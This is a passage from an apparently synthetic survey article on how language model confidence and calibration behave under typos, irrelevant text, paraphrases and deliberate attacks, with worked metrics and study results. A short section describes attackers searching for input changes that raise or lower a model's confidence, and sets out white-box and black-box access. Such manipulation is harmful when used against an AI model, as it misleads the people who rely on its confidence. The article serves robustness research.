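# Language model confidence under perturbed and adversarial inputs

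## What model confidence is and how an altered input can spoil it

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, or pieces of words, and choosing among them. It can answer almost any question, but some of its answers are wrong. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that represents the probability that a given answer is correct. People and software use it to decide what to do with the answer. A clinic might accept a suggested diagnosis at 95% confidence and send one at 40% to a physician. A company might let a cheap model answer first and pay for a stronger one only when confidence is low, an arrangement called a cascade.

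Users of language models often misspell words, rephrase questions, paste in irrelevant passages or make false claims. Some people also alter the input deliberately to manipulate the output. Such changes can make confidence unreliable in two ways. Accuracy can fall while confidence stays high, so that wrong answers appear reliable. Confidence can also change without any change in accuracy.

### Obtaining a confidence number

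A readout is a method for obtaining a confidence number from a model. Most readouts rely on token probability, sampling agreement (how much the model's sampled answers agree) or verbal confidence (the model's own statement of its confidence). *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultation, covers 27 readouts, of which ten use token probability, thirteen use sampling agreement and four use verbal confidence.

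Token probability is the probability that a model assigns to the pieces of its answer. If a model writes "Canberra" in two pieces, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.72. Products shrink as answers get longer, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead. For two pieces, this is the square root of the product, here about 0.85.

Verbal confidence is the probability a model states in its output text. For example, the prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is right, and the model writes "Canberra, 0.95". Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) point out in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that the model also assigns a probability to writing "0.95", and that it is unclear which of the two probabilities to trust.

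Sampling agreement measures a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and taking the share of runs that give the most common answer. Runs can differ because models choose words partly at random. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was asked the theme of Super Bowl 50, an American football final. With the relevant article in the prompt, every run gave "Golden anniversary", an agreement of 1.0. Without the article, two of five runs gave "Celebration of Champions" and the other three each gave a different answer, an agreement of 0.4. An answer can still be wrong when agreement is high. When asked without the article what AFC stands for, the model named an Asian football body every time, but the right answer was the American Football Conference.

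Token probabilities come from inside the model, and only some commercial services provide them. Verbal confidence and sampling agreement need only the output text, though sampling requires running the model several times for each input. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) compares all three approaches with a method that combines the model's internal confidence with the consistency of its answers.

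The same readout method can also give the same answer very different confidence scores. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it when they measured its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, although the answers were no more or less correct. To measure how a misspelling affects confidence, researchers therefore have to keep the rest of the prompt identical. Otherwise, the measurement will mix the effect of the misspelling with the effect of other changes to the prompt.

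### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and averages the gaps, with each band weighted by the number of answers in it, n<sub>b</sub>:

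$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c<sub>i</sub> and the outcome z<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect on both measures. A constant confidence of 50% always has a Brier score of 0.25.

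A different property, ranking, is whether right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

A model can rank well and still be badly overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate, before a serious attempt, its chance of settling each one. An audit left 87 valid problems. The average estimate was 0.617, but the model settled only nine, a rate of 0.103. In the band from 0.50 to 0.59, which held 42 problems, the average estimate was 0.525 and the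 success rate was 0.048. That gap of 0.477, weighted by 42/87, contributes 0.230 to the ECE, which is 0.513 across all five bands. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would receive.

The estimates were still informative. The success rate was about 5% in the lowest band and 37.5% in the band from 0.80 to 0.89, and AUROC was 0.714. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving every estimate would leave it at 0.714, while the ECE would fall to about 0.20 if the problems stayed in the same groups. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes. The model also kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, so the experiment could not show how it behaves on problems it rates lower.

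A readout can also be perfectly calibrated and give no help in choosing which answers to trust. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a readout that returns 0.5 for every answer, on questions where half the answers are right. It had a perfect ECE of 0.00, but its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. They also simulated a readout that depends on the difficulty of the question and ignores the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, so a readout can score well on both standard measures even if it has nothing to do with the particular answer.

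Overconfidence is common, though not universal. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores the verbal confidence of leading models on multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367.

### One hundred answers under three conditions

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions under three conditions: clean input, input with accidental noise, and an attack on its confidence. For simplicity, every answer within a condition has the same confidence.

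| Condition | Confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 88 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Noise | 87% | 70 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Attack | 55% | 88 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

On clean input, the model's confidence and accuracy differ by just two points. With noise, the model gets 18 fewer answers right but its confidence falls by only three points, so it is overconfident by 17 points. The attack lowers the model's confidence without changing how many answers it gets right, which leaves it underconfident by 33 points.

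ECE is worst under attack, while the Brier score is worst with noise. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the formulas for this simple case. With accuracy a and a single confidence q, ECE is |a − q| and the Brier score is a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q². The Brier formula rearranges to

$$\text{Brier} = (q - a)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

The term a(1 − a) depends only on accuracy. It rises from 0.11 to 0.21 when noise cuts the number of right answers to 70, and the attack does not change it. The term (q − a)² measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. It is close to zero on clean input, 0.03 with noise and 0.11 under attack. Noise therefore worsens the Brier score mostly by lowering accuracy, while the attack worsens it entirely through this mismatch.

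When ECE or Brier score worsens after a change of input, one also needs accuracy and average confidence from before and after the change to tell which of these happened. Yang and colleagues found the same difficulty when comparing models. Across 40 comparisons, differences in ECE had a correlation of −0.67 with differences in accuracy, so a model could appear better calibrated largely because it made fewer mistakes.

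Software that accepts any answer given with at least 80% confidence accepts 12 wrong answers on clean input and 30 on noisy input. Under attack it accepts nothing, so 88 correct answers go to a human or a more expensive model.

In real data, confidence varies from answer to answer. ECE is then at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and it can be larger because overconfident and underconfident bands cancel out in the average. AUROC can also change, whereas it stays at 0.5 throughout the example because every comparison is a tie.

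Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, measured a case much like the noise row. They tested LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a hidden answer over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. On school mathematics problems with swapped characters, accuracy fell from 0.560 to 0.373, while average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. ECE rose from 0.428 to 0.610, and AUROC fell from 0.666 to 0.575. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities. This brought average confidence closer to accuracy, reducing ECE to 0.133, but AUROC stayed at 0.575 because the correction didn't make right answers any easier to tell from wrong ones.

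Newer and larger models also lose accuracy when the input gets worse. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six of them questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with the whole collection. All six did worse with the whole collection. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 82.9% to 78.9% and Gemini-3.1-Pro from 85.2% to 67.5%. These exact figures should be treated with some caution, because an audit of the automatic grader found that several of the study's conclusions were sensitive to how it marked answers. GPT-5.6-sol had looked almost perfectly calibrated on an easy chart-reading quiz, averaging 97.9% stated confidence and 97.1% accuracy, but such a result is little guide to calibration on harder material. On the document questions, Sánchez reports that stated confidence was the same for right and wrong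 answers.

### How confidence should respond to a changed input

How a model should respond to an altered input depends on whether the input still contains the information needed to answer. If a model can work out what "Wht is the captial of Australa?" is asking, it should answer as accurately as before and with the same confidence. But if a typo deletes the patient's weight from a question about a drug dose that depends on weight, nobody can work out the dose from what remains. Accuracy has to fall, and confidence should fall with it.

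Li and colleagues express this norm as an equation. Let c(x) be the confidence on input x, and p(x) the probability that the model answers x correctly, which they estimate by sampling ten answers and grading them. For two versions of the same question, x and x′:

$$c(x') - c(x) \approx p(x') - p(x)$$

A model's confidence should change by as much as its chance of being right does. In the example with 100 answers, noise lowers the chance of being right by 0.18 but lowers confidence by only 0.03. The attack lowers confidence by 0.35 without changing the chance of being right.

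A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not fall when an input is altered. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time when the question is complete and 10% of the time when part of it is deleted. A readout that returns 50% for both versions is perfectly calibrated across the pair, but it doesn't reflect the effect of the deletion. Li and colleagues prove the general result. They split the average squared error of confidence into an error in each question's average level and an error in how confidence changes between versions of that question, and show that calibration does not limit the second error.

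The probability p in the equation is the model's own chance of being correct, which may be much lower than an ideal reader's. If a typing error that a person would barely notice makes a model fail, that model's confidence should drop, even though the question can still be fully understood. Some researchers set a stricter standard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, propose that irrelevant passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence, and Xia and colleagues ask for steady confidence when the instructions are reworded and the answer keeps its meaning. Both rules describe a model that copes well with the change. If the change lowers the model's accuracy, its confidence should fall too.

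Untrained confidence readouts often break the norm when information is missing. Li and colleagues used questions that require three paragraphs in sequence, each supplying a fact needed for the next step. When an unhelpful paragraph replaced the last one, the models' success rate was only 0.06, but their confidence, measured as the probability of choosing to answer rather than ask for more information, was 0.71. Confidence had risen with each relevant paragraph, even though the question was still unanswerable. After training on many such incomplete versions, confidence was 0.16.

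Sampling agreement showed a similar weakness when van Buuren removed more and more of the article that contained the answer. On 148 questions that depended on the article, accuracy without it was 0.05 and agreement was 0.52. Van Buuren had selected these questions because accuracy collapsed on them, so low accuracy was expected. But the selection also excluded questions on which nearly all runs agreed without the article, which makes an agreement of 0.52 stronger evidence of the weakness. The entropy of the answers, which grows as they scatter over more alternatives, followed the loss of accuracy more closely.

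### Accidents, attacks and what an attacker can see

Accidental noise and deliberate attacks require different measurements. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a work on image classifiers, distinguishes average-case performance on common corruptions from worst-case performance on small changes tailored to one classifier. The same distinction applies to confidence. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to misspell a question, and one of them lowers confidence from 90% to 20% while the rest have no effect. The average drop is 0.07 percentage points, and a careless typist will hardly ever make the harmful misspelling, but an attacker who searches for it can find it and cause the worst-case drop of 70 points. A model that does well on ordinary typing errors may therefore still be easy to attack, and a successful attack is poor evidence of how the model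 handles ordinary typing errors.

Attackers also differ in their goals. Most research on attacks studies how to change the model's answer, but an attacker may instead want to raise or lower the model's confidence without changing the answer.

How well a search succeeds depends on what the attacker can see. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and may only be able to send queries and receive replies. Gray-box attacks lie in between; the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, the learned numbers that determine the output. For attacks on confidence, the main practical difference is whether the attacker can see the weights or internal values. An attacker with white-box access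 can calculate which changes to the text are likely to move confidence most, while one with black-box access has to try changes and observe the outputs.

NIST lists confidence among the things a query to a model can return. An attacker who receives a confidence number with each reply can measure the effect of every change directly. One who receives only text has to ask the model for a number or repeat the question and count how often each answer appears, which takes more queries. NIST regards white-box assumptions as very strong and useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. It considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

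## Typos, missing accents and other character noise

Most misspellings are accidents, and most leave a sentence clear to a person. But a language model doesn't work with letters directly, so one wrong letter can change the model's input more than it changes the text.

### How a misspelling reaches the answer

Before the model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while unfamiliar strings need several. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and its misspelling "youneg", which becomes two, "you" and "neg", neither related in meaning to "young".

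The model then has to put the word back together. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) traced how this happens in Llama 2 7B and three other small models. In the first two layers, the last piece of a word collects information from the pieces before it. The model then retrieves a representation of the whole word from its weights and adds it to the last piece's internal state. Later layers mostly ignore the earlier pieces.

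They tested this process with words that are normally a single token. In one version they only split the word, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". In another they added a typo by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting one or inserting one. At the best layer of Llama 2 7B, the internal state of the last piece matched the original word for more than 80% of the split words but only about 40% of the misspelled ones. When a match at any layer counted, the figures were 93% and 66%. Splitting a word therefore does little harm by itself, and the wrong letters cause most of the failures on misspelled words. A failed match doesn't prove that the model lost the word, because the information may survive in a form that this test can't detect.

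Mistakes at this early stage can affect everything that follows. An attention vector holds the information that one position in the text gathers from the others. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that copying a single such vector from an early layer made a model reconstruct the word the vector came from instead of the word in the input.

At the end, the model turns scores into probabilities. In a multiple-choice question where option y has score s<sub>y</sub>, its probability is

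$$p_y = \frac{e^{s_y/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

where T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose four options have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0. The first gets a probability of 81% and the second 11%. If a typo makes the model reconstruct the wrong word, it may in effect answer a different question, with scores of 1, 3, 0 and 0. Confidence is still 81%, but now in the wrong option. The formula depends only on the differences between scores, and nothing in it measures how well the model recovered the words.

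A typo can also make a word unclear and bring the model's scores closer together. With scores of 2, 1.8, 0 and 0, confidence falls to 48%, which is a better response to a damaged question. Experiments are needed to determine which of these effects is more common.

### Three kinds of error in French

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and confidence on French text. They made three kinds of edit: dropping apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), dropping accents ("ecole" for "école") and replacing a letter with a neighbour on the French keyboard. For each kind, they used 200 questions from each of seven tasks, including rating product reviews, reading comprehension, mathematics and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

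Every question has an original version, a low-intensity version and a high-intensity version, which makes 4,200 triplets. Accent and keyboard edits affect about 5% of the words at low intensity and 10% at high intensity. The rates for apostrophe edits are half as large, because fewer French words contain an apostrophe. The high-intensity version keeps all the low-intensity edits and adds more, so any difference between the two comes from the added edits.

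The team tried to avoid changing the right answer. They left numbers alone and ruled out edits known to produce a different word, such as "d'eux" ("of them") turning into "deux" ("two"). Two language models screened every triplet, and three people with good French reviewed a random sample of 210 as well as the doubtful cases. Only four triplets needed replacing.

The six models were Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each had to choose an answer letter without writing out its reasoning, and its confidence was the probability of that letter relative to the other options. The results below come from 3,360 test triplets, and the other 840 were used to fit temperatures.

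Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A question adds 0.11 to the total being averaged if p is 90%, 0.69 if it is 50% and 4.6 if it is 1%, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors for all the options. It runs from 0 to 2 and is not comparable with a Brier score for the chosen answer alone.

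| Model | Accuracy (%), original → high | ECE (points) | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.96 → 72.17 | 4.67 → 5.61 | 0.370 → 0.388 | 0.654 → 0.681 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.39 → 77.08 | 6.49 → 6.02 | 0.314 → 0.323 | 0.571 → 0.589 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.65 → 79.97 | 3.77 → 4.57 | 0.276 → 0.289 | 0.506 → 0.529 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.41 → 61.07 | 23.95 → 24.19 | 0.597 → 0.608 | 1.123 → 1.130 |
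| Gemma-3-12B | 75.86 → 74.70 | 16.41 → 16.76 | 0.394 → 0.407 | 0.789 → 0.806 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.66 → 78.04 | 16.44 → 16.63 | 0.368 → 0.379 | 0.873 → 0.897 |

All six models lost accuracy, and their Brier scores and NLL got worse. The effects were small, and some could be due to chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, the increases in Brier score and NLL at high intensity were statistically significant for the three Qwen3 models but none of the Gemma models. No model's ECE changed significantly.

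Keyboard typos did the most damage at high intensity, where they lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points. They are hard to compare with apostrophe edits, which were half as numerous. Missing accents did less harm than keyboard typos at the same edit rate, and they leave the basic letters in place, which keyboard typos do not.

### Why the calibration error hardly moved

ECE stayed almost constant because average confidence fell by nearly as much as accuracy. The next table gives the changes from original to high intensity. Its last column gives the share of right-to-wrong changes that came from the quarter of right answers with the smallest original margin. The margin is the gap in probability between the top two options.

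| Model | Accuracy (points) | Average confidence (points) | NLL | Lost answers from the smallest-margin quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.79 | −1.03 | +0.027 | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.31 | −1.46 | +0.018 | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.68 | −1.41 | +0.024 | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | −1.34 | −1.10 | +0.007 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.16 | −0.81 | +0.018 | 85% |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.63 | −0.49 | +0.024 | 87% |

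Gemma-3-12B was already overconfident on the original text. The edits lowered its confidence by 0.35 points less than its accuracy, and its ECE rose by the same amount. Qwen3-32B was underconfident on the original text, and the edits lowered its confidence by twice as much as its accuracy, so its ECE rose too.

Overall ECE can stay stable while calibration changes more within one range of confidence. When Qwen3-14B gave answers at 40% to 50% confidence, its average confidence was about 46% on both the original and the high-intensity text, but its accuracy fell from 50.91% to 33.58%. In that range, the model went from 5 points underconfident to 12 points overconfident, yet its overall ECE fell slightly.

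There are two reasons for this. ECE ignores whether confidence is too high or too low, so a 17-point change in accuracy added only about 7.5 points to the band's gap between confidence and accuracy. A band with few answers also has little weight in the average. If this one held 4% of the answers, those 7.5 points would add 0.3 points to ECE, which a small improvement in another band could cancel out. Above 80% confidence, the relation between confidence and accuracy hardly changed.

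The band doesn't contain the same answers in both conditions, because an edit can move an answer from one band to another. Yu and colleagues also chose this band as an example, so it probably shows one of the larger shifts. Still, a system that treats 46% confidence as an even chance would be wrong about such answers on noisy text.

The same pattern appears in individual tasks. On sentence inference with keyboard typos, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 75.63% to 67.50%, while its ECE improved from 7.71 to 6.69. The comparison used only 160 questions, but it shows why a steady ECE is poor evidence that typos did no harm.

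### Which answers change, and what size improves

The net loss of accuracy understates how many answers changed. For Qwen3-8B at high intensity, 5.89% of answers changed, or about 198 of 3,360. About 115 went from right to wrong, 55 from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another.

The model mostly lost answers that it had barely got right. The figures for Qwen3-8B imply that it lost about 16% of the right answers in the quarter with the smallest margins and under 1% of the others. This fits the way scores become probabilities, since a slight change in the scores can reverse two options that are nearly level. In one problem, which asked for 30,000 divided by 10 and then by 10 again, Qwen3-14B kept the correct answer, 300, after the first few accents were removed. It switched to another option after one more edit, although the numbers had not changed.

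Light noise therefore produced few new confident mistakes. Wrong answers with at least 80% confidence made up 7.74% of Qwen3-8B's answers on the original text and 7.95% at high intensity. For Qwen3-32B, the share fell from 2.80% to 2.47%.

Another test compared misspelling a word with deleting it. Across all the questions, the misspelled word was more useful to the models than no word. But among the answers that went from right to wrong, the two smaller Gemma models on average scored the right option higher when the word was deleted than when it was misspelled. A misspelled word can therefore mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. The size of this effect is uncertain, because selecting only cases where the misspelling led to a wrong answer makes misspelling look worse than deletion.

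Larger models lost less accuracy. Within the Qwen3 family the loss shrank from 1.79 points to 0.68, and within Gemma 3 from 1.34 to 0.63. Their probabilities were no more stable, however. NLL rose more for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-14B, and in the Gemma family the rise grew with every step up in size.

### Temperature scaling and spelling correction

Temperature scaling changes T in the formula above. Raising T to 2 in the example with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 would lower confidence from 81% to 55% without changing the answer. Developers usually fit the temperature on clean text, so it might not suit text with errors.

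Temperatures fitted on the original French text lowered ECE, Brier score and NLL on the edited text for every model at both intensities. The best-fitting temperature changed little between original and high-intensity text, from 1.150 to 1.165 for Qwen3-8B and from 2.375 to 2.366 for Gemma-3-27B, which needed a much stronger correction.

The team corrected spelling with LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, and accepted its first suggestion if it restored an apostrophe or an accent, or fixed a letter mistyped as one on a neighbouring key. The table compares the two remedies at high intensity.

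| Model | Treatment | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 72.17 | 5.61 | 0.388 | 0.681 |
| | Temperature | 72.17 | 2.43 | 0.384 | 0.675 |
| | Spelling | 73.10 | 5.02 | 0.378 | 0.666 |
| | Both | 73.10 | 1.85 | 0.374 | 0.660 |
| Gemma-3-27B | None | 78.04 | 16.63 | 0.379 | 0.897 |
| | Temperature | 78.04 | 3.10 | 0.323 | 0.605 |
| | Spelling | 78.27 | 16.41 | 0.371 | 0.879 |
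| | Both | 78.27 | 3.41 | 0.316 | 0.592 |

Temperature scaling mostly corrected miscalibration that existed before the edits. It cut Gemma-3-27B's negative log-likelihood (NLL) by 0.292, although the edits had added only 0.024. It can't restore a correct answer that the edits pushed out of first place, because it doesn't change how the answers rank. Using a single temperature across tasks also made NLL worse on some of them.

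Spelling correction recovered about half of the accuracy Qwen3-8B had lost. At high intensity, it raised accuracy by 0.21 to 0.92 points across the six models. At low intensity, it helped five models and slightly hurt Gemma-3-12B. The checker sometimes changed a word for the worse. For Qwen3-8B at high intensity, its changes fixed 83 wrong answers but made 52 right answers wrong. On clean text, it changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

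Using both gave a lower Brier score and NLL than using either alone, for every model at both intensities. The results for spelling correction are probably optimistic, because the rules for accepting a correction closely matched the rules for creating the errors. People also skip letters, double them and run words together, and these rules would not correct those errors.

### Heavier noise and single-pass decision models

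In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested heavier noise on a different kind of model, a single-pass decision model. This kind of model takes a text and a question with a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Delaunay put typos into 5%, 10% or 20% of the content words by swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting letters, but never altered negations such as "not".

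The most detailed results are for Tev1-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, on 150 inputs from each of three data sets. In two of them, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and one of these, HANS, contains pairs with misleading grammar. The third consists of artificial notes about emergency patients. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of answers that changed.

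| Content words with typos | Sentence inference (e-SNLI) | Inference with traps (HANS) | Emergency notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.0 (2%) | 0.0 (0%) | +0.7 (1%) |
| 10% | −6.7 (9%) | −2.0 (13%) | 0.0 (4%) |
| 20% | −12.0 (17%) | −16.0 (28%) | −1.3 (3%) |

The model still performed well on the emergency notes because they contain several signs of the same condition, so it could miss one and still classify the patient correctly. The short inference questions lack this redundancy. At the 5% noise level, the HANS results were identical to those on clean text, probably because 5% of the words in a short sentence often rounds down to zero.

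The effect on calibration is less certain. With typos in 20% of content words, ECE rose by 4.9 points on the first data set and 5.9 on HANS, but both 95% intervals include zero, and a sample of 150 is too small to settle the question. Accuracy fell by 12 and 16 points, so the smaller rises in ECE suggest that confidence also fell, though by less than accuracy did.

Delaunay compared more models at the 20% level, pooling the three data sets, and found that accuracy fell by 3.3 to 11.3 points. The results for model size were mixed, although Delaunay concludes that robustness improves steadily with size. Tev1-4B changed 8.0% of its answers, half as many as the smaller model in its family. But Laya, the smallest model tested at 0.42 billion parameters, changed only 7.8%, while Clef-Flash, with 9 billion, changed 10.4%. The answer format also mattered. Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model, changed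 10.7% of its answers when it had to pick a single letter and 14.9% when it wrote out its probabilities as text.

Delaunay also tested adding a neutral, irrelevant sentence without changing the spelling. Accuracy changed by only −3.3 to +1.3 points, but between 2.0% and 7.3% of answers changed. When Qwen3.5-4B picked a single letter, 7.3% of its answers changed, but its accuracy stayed exactly the same because the gains and losses cancelled out. Tev1-0.8B's ECE fell slightly on all three data sets, but only the 3.4-point drop on the emergency notes was distinguishable from zero. Removing capitals and punctuation had similarly small effects, lowering accuracy by at most 4 points.

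Even small changes can matter to software that relies on a confidence threshold. Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited Laya and the commercial decision model Jev 1.13. They set thresholds on clean text so that the accepted answers would reach a promised accuracy, and found that ordinary typing noise pushed accuracy below that level. This is compatible with the French results on temperature, because a temperature can remain a good fit on average even when there are a few extra mistakes above the threshold. If a system promises 99% accuracy and accepts 800 answers, it can make at most eight mistakes, and five or six more would take it below 99%.

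The accuracy of LLaDA, the diffusion model whose confidence stayed near 98%, collapsed partly because random character swaps can scramble the numbers in a mathematics problem and make it unsolvable. Yadav and colleagues also tested real human misspellings that left the numbers intact. These lowered AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.666 to 0.633, while random swaps lowered it to 0.575.

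All these errors were random or came from ordinary typing, but attackers can also use typos to lower the confidence a model states in words.

### Larger general-purpose models

A literature search found no test of how typos affect the confidence of current frontier models. The closest results concern accuracy. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Errors in jamo, the letters that make up a Korean syllable block, consistently lowered the accuracy of both models by more than missing spaces did, even though Qwen3-235B is about seven times the size of the largest model in the French study.

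Research on sampling agreement has a similar gap. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short science answers. Typos and simulated scanning errors made its grades less accurate. In a separate experiment, they ran the model ten times on each answer and withheld the grade when too few runs agreed, which made the remaining grades more accurate. They did not combine the two experiments, so it is unclear whether the runs would agree less on the misspelled answers that the model grades wrongly.

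## Paraphrases and changes of prompt wording

A paraphrase need not contain any misspellings, but it still changes the sequence of tokens, and a model's probabilities depend on the exact sequence. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" have the same answer, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, but the model may give it a higher probability after the phrasing that more closely resembles its training text. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as overfitting, meaning that the model has partly learned to connect answers with particular words rather than with the meaning of the question.

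A prompt can contain a question, an instruction on how to answer and a request for confidence. Rewording the question or the instruction can change both the answer and the confidence. If the model has already answered, rewording the request for confidence can change only the confidence.

Changing the layout of a prompt can greatly reduce a small model's accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, had five small models sort news stories by topic and film reviews by sentiment. When the instruction came before the text instead of next to the request for an answer, accuracy fell for every model on both tasks, by 6 to 47 percentage points. The same change made little difference on two sets of harder reasoning questions. Rewording a prompt can also stop a model from stating its confidence as a number that software can read. After one paraphrase, Mistral-7B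 gave such a number in only 0.2% of its replies about film reviews.

### Variation between wordings and within one wording

A model's answers to a question can vary because the wording changes or because the model chooses words partly at random. Let Y be 1 if a run names Campbell-Bannerman and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the wording. The law of total variance separates the two sources:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\left[\text{Var}(Y \mid w)\right]}_{\text{within one wording}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_w\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w]\right)}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

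Suppose two models each answer both wordings many times. Each names Campbell-Bannerman in 70% of all its runs, so each has a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

| | Share of runs, wording 1 | Share of runs, wording 2 | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Model B | 100% | 40% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

For model B, the variance within a wording is 0 for the first wording and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the second, an average of 0.12. The variance between wordings is 0.09, because the two shares each lie 0.3 from their mean. Someone who repeated only the first wording would see perfect agreement and conclude that model B was certain.

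In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recorded whether models answered each benchmark question correctly under many harmless changes to the prompt, including typos, extra punctuation and paraphrases. They separated the variance in correctness between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, from the variance within each question across versions of its prompt. The within-question variance was about half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits on the effect of the prompt changes, because the team ran each prompt only once and so could not separate that effect from random variation between runs.

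Paraphrases harmed most models less than the other changes did. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by 0.38 points on average, compared with 6.49 for the most harmful change to individual words. The corresponding drops for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, were 5.66 and 9.32 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised language may have made the questions easier to answer. If so, paraphrases written by people could do more harm.

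*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty (prompt wording, gaps in knowledge and random word choice in the answer) and measures each in a separate experiment. The three results don't add up to a total. The wording experiment takes one answer per paraphrase, so random word choice can also raise its result.

### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Free-text answers are harder to compare than zeros and ones, because "USA" and "the United States" differ in form and agree in meaning. Cox and colleagues therefore convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and add up the variances of those numbers. This total splits in the same way as above. Their prompt sensitivity ratio is the share that lies between wordings:

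$$\rho = \frac{U_{\text{between}}}{U_{\text{between}} + U_{\text{within}}}$$

A tiny constant, left out here, prevents division by zero.

The ratio is above zero even for a model that ignores wording, because averages over only a few answers per wording differ by chance. The variance of an average of n answers is 1/n of the variance of a single answer, so chance produces a ratio of roughly 1/n, which is 17% with six answers per wording and 50% with two.

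The team compared two versions of Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023. Meta trained the base version only to predict text and trained the chat version further on human feedback. Both versions answered each of 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset 12 times. The team varied how many paraphrases of a question the 12 answers were spread across.

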